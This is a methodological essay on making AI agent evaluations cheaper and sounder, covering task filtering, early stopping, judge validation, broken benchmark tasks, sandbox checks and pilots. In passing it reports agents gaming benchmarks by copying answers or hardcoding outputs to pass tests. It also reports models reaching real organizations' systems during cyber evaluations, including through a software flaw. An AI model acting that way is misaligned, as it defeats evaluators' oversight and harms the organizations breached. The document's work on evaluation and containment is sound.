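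Selecting tasks preserved the ranking of agents better than their scores. When Ndzomga tested agents whose scaffolds were missing from the past data, the best selection methods still put about 90 percent of pairs in the right order but explained only 65 percent of the variation in scores. The filter is therefore suitable for comparing agents but not for estimating how often one succeeds. It also needs past results. Ndzomga recommends five to ten complete runs to start with and about fifteen for stable comparisons, so a new benchmark needs those runs before the filter can be used. The filter can also leave too few tasks to use, as it did on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark where only four of the 65 tasks fell in the middle range.

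Choosing tasks this way can also distort a budget estimate. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) found that attempts at the hardest SWE-bench tasks cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for mid-range ones. Filtering tasks by their true pass rates underestimated the cost of the full benchmark by 20 percent. Filtering by pass rates estimated from a small random sample, which is more practical, was off by about 3 percent.

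Another way is to keep all the tasks but end some rollouts early. *EarlyEval*, by Shi and colleagues, works because it is often clear whether an agent will succeed before it finishes. In one of their examples, a coding agent took 45 steps but made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing it. In other rollouts, an agent keeps trying the same edit and getting the same error.

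Shi and colleagues trained two small statistical models on past rollouts with known results. One predicts success and the other failure, using signs such as how often the agent has edited files, repeated itself or triggered errors. Both update their predictions after every step, and the rollout ends once either reaches a set confidence threshold. On SWE-bench Verified, a 95 percent threshold ended about 35 percent of rollouts early, and the predicted results were correct 95 percent of the time. This saved 26 percent of steps and 33 percent of input tokens, and shifted agents' scores by 1.1 percentage points on average. Lowering the threshold to 75 percent saved 63 percent of steps, but the average shift rose to 4.1 points.

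Failure was easier to predict than success. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks involving many tools, the success model almost never predicted success with high confidence, and nearly all of the 23 percent saving came from stopping rollouts that were going to fail. Prediction was harder with unfamiliar scaffolds than with unfamiliar models, because a scaffold affects the pattern of an agent's steps.

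Shi and colleagues don't recommend the method for a new benchmark, which has no past rollouts to learn from, or for scores meant for publication. A team looking for a two-point difference between instructions should be equally wary of a one-point shift, especially if the new instruction changes the behavior that the predictions depend on. The honesty study couldn't use early stopping because it measures whether the agent's closing report is true, and an agent stopped at step 23 never writes one.

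### Stopping the main run partway

If an experiment is meant to choose the best of several candidates, a team can drop the weak ones as it goes. In successive halving, every candidate gets the same small budget, the worse half drops out, and the survivors get more each round. With 32 candidates and $320, a team could spend $64 in each of five rounds. Each candidate would get $2 in the first round, and the two remaining in the last round would get $32 each.

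Srinivasan and Menzies tested this by replaying results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Running all 34 agent configurations on 48 SWE-bench tasks cost $5,399.89. Successive halving reached its target for $353.62, or 6.6 percent of that. Choosing tasks at random took $755.98 to do equally well.

The target was lenient, however. A choice counted as correct if the agent was affordable and statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best affordable agent, and the method had to choose correctly 80 percent of the time. With only 48 tasks, many agents are statistically indistinguishable. For a difference between two agents to reach the usual standard of significance, one must succeed on at least six tasks that the other fails, a gap of 12.5 percentage points, even if the reverse never happens. In one comparison, the leader was statistically indistinguishable from an agent that scored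 14.6 points lower and cost a fifth as much. When Srinivasan and Menzies spent 25 percent of the full cost, successive halving found the single best affordable agent only 60.5 percent of the time, although its choices were just 1.4 points worse on average.

The 6.6 percent figure also depends on knowing what each rollout will cost before running it, which a real team doesn't. Without that knowledge, successive halving was cheapest on four of the seven benchmarks, instead of cheapest or tied on all seven. On a tight budget, it could also eliminate an expensive agent before testing it once.

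Medical researchers have a way to stop a trial that compares only two treatments. In a futility analysis, they look at the results partway through and stop if the trial is unlikely to succeed. A common measure is conditional power, the chance of a statistically significant result at the end, given the results so far and an assumption about the rest. For a trial with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect it was designed for, the formula is

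conditional power = 1 − Φ[(1.96 − *Z*√*t* − 2.80(1 − *t*)) / √(1 − *t*)]

where *t* is the fraction of patients recruited, *Z* measures how strongly the results so far favor the treatment, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. This version assumes that the remaining patients will benefit as much as the researchers originally hoped. If the treatment has shown no benefit at all (*Z* = 0) halfway through, the trial still has a 21 percent chance of succeeding. If it has shown none after three quarters of the patients, the chance is 0.6 percent.

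*An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials* (Sully, Julious and Nicholl, 2014) simulated this rule on 33 British trials. Checking each trial after 75 percent of recruitment, and stopping it if conditional power was below 30 percent, would have stopped ten trials that went on to fail and none that succeeded. Checking at the halfway point would have stopped no trials. The later check would have avoided recruiting 807 patients, only about 4 percent of the total across the 33 trials, which averaged 615 patients each.

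Looking earlier could save more, but early results are less precise. *Optimality criteria for futility stopping boundaries for group sequential designs* warns that an imprecise interim effect can lead to a false stop, where a trial is abandoned for futility when it should have continued. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* says futility analysis is most appropriate for larger trials in the middle and late phases. Agent experiments have an advantage here because rollouts finish in minutes or hours, so a team can look at the results whenever it likes.

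Researchers can also stop an experiment early once their estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool for this from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The tool keeps sampling until, for example, there is a 97 percent probability that the true score lies within a range five percentage points wide. In nine tests of about 2,000 planned trials each, it cut 57 to 97 percent of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

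The savings were largest for answers graded on a continuous scale. With pass-or-fail grading, which is common for agents, they were 59 to 84 percent. The tests used ten repeats per question on ordinary question-answering and writing benchmarks, so an agent experiment with three repeats per task would probably save less. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts may look like one that never does, so when the measured success rate falls below 1 percent, Pilditch's tool treats the range as five times wider than it is, which delays stopping.

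### Choosing between a gate and a cheaper run

All of these methods assume that the grades are reasonably accurate. If the honesty study had kept its judge, which did about as well as random guessing, successive halving would have picked a winning instruction more or less by chance. A futility analysis would probably have found no difference between the instructions and stopped the study, and the team might have concluded that rewording doesn't work. *EarlyEval* learns from past grades, so it would also have learned the judge's mistakes. Ndzomga likewise points out that errors in a flawed benchmark bias the average score, and that running more tasks doesn't correct the bias.

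A cheaper main run is therefore the better choice when other people have already tested the grader and tasks and the team expects to repeat the measurement many times, as when a developer compares dozens of versions of a coding agent on a well-checked benchmark. If the judge, the tasks or the environment is new, a gate is the better choice. A new setup also has no past rollouts, so the team can't use *EarlyEval* or the mid-range filter at first, but successive halving and interim stopping can still work.

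A team can use a gate and also make the main run cheaper, but a cheaper run can make the gate worth less. If the $5,000 run in the earlier example shrinks to $2,000 and a sound result is still worth $20,000, catching a flaw saves less money and a false stop loses slightly more. A gate with a 2 percent false-stop rate then gains $178 instead of $940, and one with a 10 percent rate loses $830. These figures assume that failing the gate ends the study. If the team can always repair the flaw for $500, the gate with the 10 percent rate still gains $4,595, because most of its value comes from saving a $20,000 result that the flaw would have ruined.

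## Checks that need no new agent rollouts

Before running any new rollouts, a team can find many of the flaws that ruin agent experiments. The cheapest checks need only a laptop and synthetic data. Others need old transcripts, a few days of human labeling or a modest number of model calls.

### Analysis code and identical conditions

In the honesty study, each of the four instructions gets 1,500 rollouts. Before running any, the team can write a short program that makes up 1,500 results per instruction, with false reports 20 percent of the time under the old wording and 15 percent under a new one. The team then runs its real analysis script on the made-up file. A single file should usually give a difference within about three points of the correct five points, and the average over 1,000 files should be almost exactly five. An average of minus five would mean the labels had been swapped. The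 made-up files should also include crashed rollouts and missing labels, because the real ones will, and a script that drops them without warning can bias the result.

A team can also compare two identical conditions, where the correct answer is no difference. Companies call this an A/A test, after the A/B tests that compare two versions of a web page. If the team has old results from one instruction, it can split them at random into two groups, run the analysis, and repeat this 1,000 times. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 comparisons should be significant, and anything from 36 to 64 is within normal chance variation.

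One common fault this check finds is treating repeated runs of one task as independent evidence. Runs of an easy task mostly succeed and runs of a hard one mostly fail, so five runs of the same task give the team less information than one run of each of five tasks. Suppose half of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks, and the team tests two instructions on separate sets of tasks. If the instructions work equally well, an analysis that ignores the repeats will still report a significant difference 26 percent of the time.

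The honesty study uses the same tasks for every instruction, so the same mistake has the opposite effect. False alarms fall to 0.6 percent, but the chance of detecting a real effect drops from the planned 80 percent to about 51 percent. A team could easily mistake the lack of false alarms for good news, so it's worth also running the analysis on made-up data with a known difference. In both checks, the data need the same structure as the real study, with the same number of tasks and repeats.

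Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tested whether a language model playing the part of real customers could predict the results of 67 past marketing experiments at a large online retailer. They first used an A/A phase to improve their setup, showing the simulated customers the same marketing material in both conditions so that the true effect was zero. They also asked the simulated customers about a period before the experiment, for which the researchers already knew what each real customer had done.

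Comparison with the known behavior of real customers showed that the simulated customers were too active. An ordinary A/A comparison could have missed this, since customers who are equally overactive in both conditions show no difference. Hut and Masoero fitted a curve that converted the model's answers into realistic rates, then applied it when they simulated the experiments. On the 16 experiments where they tried this, it cut the squared prediction error by a factor of about 77.

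### Records that already exist

Old transcripts can be reused without running the agents again. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all their rollouts, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, and used a language model to search the logs of four benchmarks for strange behavior. Some agents looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and found the answers there. Others booked flights with the wrong credit card. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the prompt included an instruction not to guess, and some models withheld answers they had found because they weren't certain of them.

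Any of these problems could ruin a new study on the same tasks. Researchers studying persistence, for instance, would count an agent as giving up when it was only obeying the instruction not to guess. A team that reads the old logs first can change the prompt or choose another benchmark.

The team doesn't need to read many transcripts. If a fault affects 5 percent of rollouts, a random sample of 60 transcripts has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. If it affects 2 percent, the team needs about 150 transcripts for the same chance. This assumes that the reader recognizes the fault, which is harder when it is a subtle error than when the agent downloads the answers.

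Old records also contain pass rates, costs and transcripts that people can label to test a judge. In the honesty study, such records showed that the planned tasks were too easy. But even if last year's logs are clean, they are only weak evidence that the current setup works, because the model or interface may have changed since. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that a change to OpenAI's interface broke several scaffolds. A fault in old logs is still a good reason to investigate.

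### Tasks and scoring

A team can check a task by running simple programs in place of the agent. A program that does nothing must score 0. If it earns points, the grader is giving credit for something other than the work. A program that submits a known good solution must score 1. If it doesn't, the task may be impossible or the test environment may be broken. A program that takes a shortcut to avoid the skill the task is supposed to measure must fail.

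*Autonomous Science Bench* applies all three to its tasks, which measure how well agents choose experiments. In one, an agent can order measurements of 60 copper alloys out of 736, in three rounds, to find those that are best at turning carbon dioxide into propylene. It then submits a model that predicts how well other alloys will do. The agent succeeds only if it finds enough good alloys and its model ranks unseen ones well. (The benchmark calls these two requirements "gates", but they score an agent and don't decide whether a study goes ahead.)

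The researchers set the pass marks by simulating simple strategies on the data, without any AI agents. They used four criteria:

1. The reference solution passes with at least 10 percent to spare.
2. Strategies that ignore the measurements fail on at least 90 percent of the different ways of dividing the data.
3. Passing requires an agent to find no more than half of the good designs available.
4. The data for scoring predictions contain enough good designs. If the score depends on the top 20 predictions, there must be at least 20.

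In the propylene task, only 14 of the 736 alloys are good. Ordering 60 at random would find about one good alloy. A textbook ranking of metals finds about two, choosing the most dilute alloys finds about four, and the optimization method from the original chemistry study finds about five. The reference solution finds eight. The researchers set the pass mark at seven, which is more than any simple strategy finds and is also the highest mark the third criterion allows.

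Checks for shortcuts led to changes in several tasks. In a protein sensor design task, counting the mutations in each variant ranked the later variants fairly well without any measurements (a score of 0.729, where 1 is perfect). The original scientists had used a model to help choose those later variants, which left a pattern in the data, so the benchmark excludes those variants. In a magnetic alloy task, choosing the 64 compositions closest to a region already known from the literature found 39 of the best 60, so the scoring now requires agents to search two separate regions.

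The reference solution for a task about catalysts for producing oxygen is less convincing than the others. It used catalog order to break ties, and it passed with only 6 of 12 orderings of the catalog. The released version uses one of those six, so the task is solvable, but another sensible solution could fail it through bad luck.

### How often tasks are broken

A task can pass the do-nothing and reference checks and still be flawed. Many SWE-bench tasks are unfair, even though every task should pass both checks automatically. Each task comes from a real bug that programmers fixed, and the grader uses the tests they wrote for the fix, which fail on the original code and pass on the programmers' solution.

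OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious problems in 59.4 percent of the 138. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of the original solution. One task, for example, is to add a feature to a code checker, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

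The 59.4 percent figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for a strong model. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark if all the others are sound. These flaws remained even though three engineers had checked every candidate task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken.

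A fault can make a task too hard or too easy. Some SWE-bench Pro tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass, and the engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent on the benchmark, so if 30 percent of its tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Broken tasks would especially distort the results of the honesty study. If an agent fixes a bug correctly and says so, but an unfair test rejects the fix, the study will count an honest report as a lie. This might happen more often with a stronger model than a weaker one, because the stronger model solves more of the unfairly graded tasks.

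A small team can't pay five engineers to review every task, but it can read 20 chosen at random. If 16 percent of the tasks are broken, the sample has about a 97 percent chance of including at least one broken task. The team can also write a second correct solution to a few tasks, using different names and a different structure. An overly strict test that passes the original solution may fail the second one.

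The team has to run these checks on its own machines, since a task that works elsewhere may fail there because of a different software version. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists results for only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones Epoch could validate on its own systems. Shortcuts can also depend on what the environment contains. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

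### The grader

A judge needs checking against human labels. Ideally, two people label the same transcripts without seeing each other's answers or the judge's, and then settle their disagreements. The team can then count the judge's misses and false alarms. For a judge that detects false reports, sensitivity is the share of false reports it flags, and specificity is the share of true reports it doesn't flag.

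Overall accuracy can be misleading when few reports are false. If 5 percent of reports are false, a judge that never flags anything is right 95 percent of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

If the true rate of false reports is *p*, the rate that the judge reports will be

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the false reports it catches, and the second is the true reports it flags by mistake. Solving for *p* gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

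true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 8 percent of reports, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 3.5 percent

which is less than half of what the judge reported. Out of 1,000 reports, about 35 are false, and the judge catches 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 965 true ones, so 60 percent of its flags are wrong.

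The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the team measured specificity on 100 true reports and the judge got 95 right, the real value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98, and the corrected rate anywhere from zero to about 7 percent. To know the specificity to within one percentage point, the team would need to label about 1,800 true reports. For rare behavior, having people check everything the judge flags may take less work. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the cases the judge missed.

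A comparison between instructions needs less precision, because the same errors affect both sides. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both instructions, then

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The honesty study tested its judge on ten true and ten false reports, and the judge matched 11 of the 20 labels. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.1, so a real difference of ten percentage points would appear as one point. With a judge that just meets the pass mark of 16, the same difference would appear as six points. The team would then need roughly 2.8 times as many rollouts as with a perfect judge to detect the difference equally well, which is a good reason to aim above the pass mark.

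The formula fails if the judge makes different errors under different instructions. A reworded instruction may lead agents to write longer and more cautious reports, and the judge may be more likely to accept a false report if it is cautious. The measured difference between instructions would then partly reflect the judge's bias toward cautious wording. To check for this, the team has to label transcripts from each instruction separately.

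### A judge check with four labels

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a handful of labels can go wrong. In its system, the model behind an agent also writes a small set of judges, which decide whether the agent should try a task again. The researchers tested whether ten expert labels could improve the judges in each of five settings. Three involved customer service, for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, and two involved everyday apps. The researchers used the benchmarks' own scores in place of an expert's labels.

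Six of the ten labels went into finding a better way to combine the judges' scores. The other four served as a gate. The researchers adopted the new version only if it agreed with more of those four labels than the original did, without adding errors of either kind. They later measured how often the chosen judges were wrong across the full set of tasks in four of the worlds:

| World | Original agreement | Revised agreement | Version used | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly failed |
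|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100% | 75% | Original | 39% | 26% |
| Retail | 66.7% | 83.3% | Revised | 53% | 25% |
| Telecom | 100% | 100% | Original | 13% | 23% |
| Apps, normal | 100% | 100% | Original | 29% | 23% |
| Apps, challenge | 100% | 100% | Original | – | – |

The airline judges agreed with all four labels, then passed 39 percent of the agent's failed attempts. That isn't surprising with so few labels. Their error rates imply they were right roughly 70 percent of the time, and judges that accurate match all four labels about 24 percent of the time.

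The honesty study's 20-label check passes judges of that quality just as often. The extra labels mainly make the check less likely to reject good judges. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time has a 34 percent chance of getting at least one of four labels wrong, but a 4 percent chance of failing the 20-label check.

Another problem is that the retail figures, 66.7 and 83.3 percent, can't have come from four labels, which allow only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent agreement. They would fit four and then five correct out of six. The only revision the gate accepted seems to have rested on a single extra match, and the retail judges went on to pass more than half of all failed attempts.

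The judges were still useful for their original purpose. They were used only to decide when the agent should retry and which attempt to keep, so wrongly failing a good attempt usually led to no more than one extra attempt. Asgari and colleagues found that retrying raised success rates by 1.0 to 4.6 points. The retail judges would be much worse for measuring success rates. Their sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.22, so a real ten-point difference between two agents would appear as about two points.

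### Reading the model without a rollout

Some checks use the model under study without running it as an agent. Of these, a forward pass takes the least compute. The model processes a text once and produces a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can read these probabilities, or the model's internal activations, without generating any text.

In the honesty study, the team could take an old transcript of a failed task, add one of the four instructions, and compare how likely the model is to begin its report with "I fixed the bug" or "I could not fix the bug". The model reads a 100,000-token transcript only once, whereas a 50-step rollout of that length involves reading 2.45 million tokens. This check is also much less noisy than a rollout, because the team sees the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated runs.

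If the probabilities are the same under all four instructions, the new wording probably makes no difference at that point, and a large experiment doesn't seem worth running. One research team cancelled a planned experiment because of a forward-pass result. A difference in probabilities is weaker evidence that the wording matters, since a model that reasons before it answers may still give the same report under each instruction. Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, and reading activations generally requires an open-weight model.

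The next step up is to give each model the same old transcripts and have it write a single reply, the closing report. With 20 failed tasks, four instructions and three models, this takes 240 replies and about 24 million input tokens, roughly as many as ten full rollouts. People could then read all 240 reports to test the instructions without relying on the judge.

This check would show whether the models understand the instructions and whether the wording changes what they write, but not what happens earlier in a rollout. An instruction to be honest about unfinished work might make an agent work longer or give up sooner, and neither effect would appear in a transcript that somebody else's agent produced under the old wording. Kapoor and colleagues similarly note that agents can get stuck in loops or fail catastrophically in ways that a model answering a single question cannot. Some proxies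 have looked sound in testing and still misled the researchers who relied on them.

Chat tests are most reliable when a single positive result is enough to answer the question. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested whether models had seen the tasks during training. It had GPT-5 question three other models in ordinary chat for up to 15 turns per task, varying the prompts to get them to recall the solution. All three reproduced details of some tasks that they could hardly have guessed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, recited the description and the exact code change.

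If a model can recite a task's solution, it has almost certainly seen it, so the team should drop the task. A model may also have seen the solution, and may do better on the task because of it, without being able to recite it. The same test found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model could produce a complete solution word for word, but the models may still have seen those tasks.

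To interpret a proxy's score, the team needs to know what score guessing would get. The simulated customers in Hut and Masoero's study correctly predicted whether a marketing change would help or hurt in 70 percent of cases. Always predicting "help" would have been right 57 percent of the time. Even repeating the real experiment would have given the same answer only 69 percent of the time, because most effects were small and the measurements were noisy. The simulation also leaned toward predicting positive effects, which raised its score because most of the real results were positive. On a measure that takes confidence into account, it scored 0.70, below the 0.75 that a constant 50-50 forecast would have scored. Hut and Masoero concluded that the results were not clear evidence of any ability to predict the direction of an effect.

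### The test environment's isolation

An agent needs a closed environment if any part of its task would cause harm in the real world. Cybersecurity evaluations are the clearest case, because they ask a model to break into practice systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during such evaluations. Anthropic found this by reviewing its old logs after OpenAI reported a similar incident, and it urged other laboratories to review theirs.

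The models reached real systems because outside companies had misconfigured the test environments they supplied, according to *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. A model told this has some reason to treat a real system as part of the exercise, so the fault also undermined the measurement. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Anthropic suspended all of its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic also had to notify the affected organizations.

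A short script can test for an open connection without involving a model. It runs inside the environment and tries to reach an outside server that the team controls, along with any internal systems that should be off limits. The environment passes only if every attempt fails. Because a script with a typo would also fail to connect, the team should first run it somewhere with an open connection to confirm that it works. The test should be repeated whenever the environment changes, and a team that uses an outside supplier should run the test itself.

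Watching what agents do is a poor substitute for the script, which would find an open connection on the first attempt whether or not any agent had used it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six of them, according to its report, quoted in Willison (2026). At that rate, about one run in 23,500, a trial of 1,000 rollouts would have had only a 4 percent chance of including such a run, if they were spread evenly.

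A connection test has limits too. OpenAI (2026) reports that in the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, its models had no direct internet access but got out through a previously unknown flaw in another piece of software. A script that tried the ordinary routes would have passed the setup because those routes were closed. For agents with strong hacking skills, a team therefore also needs monitoring during the run and somebody with the authority to stop it.

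Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on June 27, and that staff traced the activity to the agents. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, and the breach followed in July. We can't know whether stopping then would have prevented it, but a rule written in advance to halt the evaluation automatically if agents moved through the network would have removed the decision from the staff on call.

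## Running a small pilot of real rollouts

Once the judge, tasks and sandbox have passed their checks, a pilot is the cheapest way for the team to get its first look at the agent working under the study's conditions. Suppose the team behind the honesty study has found a better judge and harder tasks. It could pick 20 tasks at random and run each three times with one model and the old instruction, for 60 rollouts. It could then run five tasks once with each of the other 11 combinations of model and instruction, for 55 more. At $1.84 a rollout, the pilot would cost about $212, or 2 percent of the main run. The team should use the real scaffold, time limits and judge throughout, and keep these rollouts out of the final analysis.

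### What only a real run shows

The first thing to look at is cost, because a few runs can give a badly wrong budget. wshoffner.dev's *I Tried to Prove Agent-Readiness Saves Tokens. 52 Runs Later, I Can't* reports a test of whether adding guide files to a code repository saves an AI agent work. In ten runs of the same task on the same files, the number of tokens the agent read for the first time ranged from 2,554 to 15,417. Most of the spread came from whether the agent, near the end of a run, opened a 713-line file whole or searched it for the lines it needed. With that much variation, an average from five runs could easily be off by 60 percent, and an average from 60 runs by about 17 percent.

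The engineer also noticed that the first run of every batch cost more than the rest, because later runs could reuse text the provider had already processed. Running all of one condition first would have made this extra cost look like an effect of the condition, so the engineer alternated which condition went first.

A pilot can also show whether the agent sees what the researchers are testing. The engineer's main guide file was 142 lines long, and the agent read only the first 60, so it missed the section most relevant to the task. In another version of the experiment, the agent fetched files remotely and never opened the guide. In the honesty study, the team should confirm that the instruction is still in the model's input when the agent writes its final report, since some scaffolds shorten the history of a long run.

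Crashes, time-outs and cut-off replies should be counted separately for each condition, because they can look like an effect if they are more common in one. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026), a single-author preprint that discloses an AI assistant drafted it, compared how well two models write software tests. A limit of 16,000 output tokens silently cut off the wordier model's replies, which were then scored as failures. Such cut-offs are easy to spot in a pilot when several replies end at exactly the same length.

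Success rates can also be so high or low that no effect could show. In the engineer's study, the agent got the right answer in all 52 runs, so the guide files couldn't have improved accuracy. Otterson scored tests by planting small bugs in a program and counting how many the tests caught. After Otterson fixed the output limit, both models' tests caught 98.6 to 100 percent of the bugs in three of the four programs. Only five bugs were caught by one model's tests and missed by the other's. The same model's tests caught all five, but statistical significance would have required at least six.

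A perfect score in a small pilot doesn't prove that a task set is too easy. An agent that succeeds 86 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20.

### What agents do instead of the task

The team should read the pilot transcripts as well as score them. The log search by Kapoor and colleagues shows how much the scores can leave out. The search covered 1,634 transcripts from 36 combinations of model and scaffold on three of the benchmarks. The researchers looked for six kinds of behavior and checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

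Some agents took shortcuts instead of doing the tasks. Looking up the answers online was rare, with eight cases on AssistantBench. On SciCode and on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published studies, some wrote plausible-looking answers directly into their code to pass the tests. This would complicate the honesty study, because such an agent could truthfully report "all tests pass" and still mislead the reader about whether it did the work. Before the main run, the team needs to decide how to label such reports.

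Other agents failed for reasons that had little to do with ability. In roughly 40 percent of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had met at least one obstacle such as a browser crash or an unavailable file. In more than 60 percent of failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction. The instructions sometimes conflicted. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

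A small pilot would expose the common problems. If half of 60 rollouts fail and 40 percent of the failures involve an obstacle, the team will see about 12 examples. The team could easily miss rare problems, such as an agent looking up the answers, so it still needs to read transcripts from the main run even after a successful pilot.

Reading the first few prompts in full can also catch problems. Benchmark tasks had leaked into one HAL scaffold, and comparing one pilot prompt with the task list could have exposed the leak before the team paid for the scaffold's runs.

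### More tasks or more repeats

The pilot repeats each task so the team can separate the variation between tasks from the variation between runs of the same task. If the main run has *T* tasks with *k* repeats each, the variance of its average score is

variance = (between-task variance / *T*) + (within-task variance / (*T* × *k*))

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the agent's true score on tasks of that kind. Adding repeats shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

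The balance between the two kinds of variation differs from one benchmark to another. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), which used 64 trials per question, reports that about 70 percent of the variance lay between tasks on FRAMES, a set of questions that involve finding and combining facts. On the hardest level of GAIA, the share was only 30 percent for GPT-4o. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the formula gives these standard errors:

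| Design | Rollouts | 30% of variance between tasks | 70% of variance between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 500 | 3.3 points | 4.4 points |
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 500 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |

Five hundred tasks run once each give a more precise score than 100 tasks run any number of times. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeats help, using 99 programming problems and 16 models. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the range of uncertainty by 14 percent for the median model and by at most 23 percent for any model. About 80 percent of the problems gave the same result in all five runs. However, the models gave single answers at a fairly low randomness setting, and agents vary more. *Hidden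 Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found the same pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a pilot-guided plan that prioritized new questions.

Coding agents seem to fall somewhere in the middle. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, an agent solved an average of 34.4 percent of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between full runs of the benchmark. By the formula, about half of the variance was within tasks. Given five attempts per task, the agent would solve 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once but only 15.5 percent every time.

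The runs diverged early. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then the agent planned to "search for" a piece of code in one and to "check" the source in the other. It put its fix in the wrong place in the first run and solved the task in the second.

There are still good reasons to repeat tasks. If the team cares only about the tasks in front of it, as when it tracks one agent on a fixed benchmark, the between-task term drops out and repeats are as useful as new tasks. Much the same is true when two conditions use the same tasks, because a hard task is hard for both. The variance of the difference between them is then

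(variance of the effect across tasks / *T*) + (2 × within-task variance / (*T* × *k*))

If a new instruction lowers the rate of false reports about equally on every task, the first term is close to zero, and only the total number of rollouts matters. If the instruction helps on some tasks and hurts on others, using more tasks is better.

Repeats also make sense when new tasks are expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues give the best number as

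*k* = √[(within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]

If the two variances are equal, a new task costs $50, and a rollout costs $1.84, the best number of rollouts per task is about five. If the tasks already exist and cost nothing to add, one rollout per task is best.

Estimating both variances for these formulas requires at least two runs per task. Suppose the agent runs three times on each task in the 20-task pilot. It succeeds all three times on seven tasks, twice on four, once on three and never on six. Each of the seven tasks with mixed results has an estimated within-task variance of 1/3, and the rest have zero, so the average is 0.117. The variance of the 20 task averages is 0.180. Part of that is noise from having only three runs per task, so the team subtracts 0.117/3 and gets a between-task variance of 0.141. About 55 percent of the total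 variance is between tasks.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per task. In their data, such a pilot on half of the problems estimated the between-task share on the other half to within about 10 percentage points on average. A team with a fixed set of tasks can also use the pilot to decide how many runs each task gets. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage plan that gives every task a few runs, then divides the remaining runs among the tasks according to the results. In the ideal division, a task the agent solves half the time gets 2.3 times as many runs as one it solves 95 percent of the time. Two pilot runs aren't enough to tell such tasks apart reliably, because a task the agent solves half the time gives two matching results half the time.

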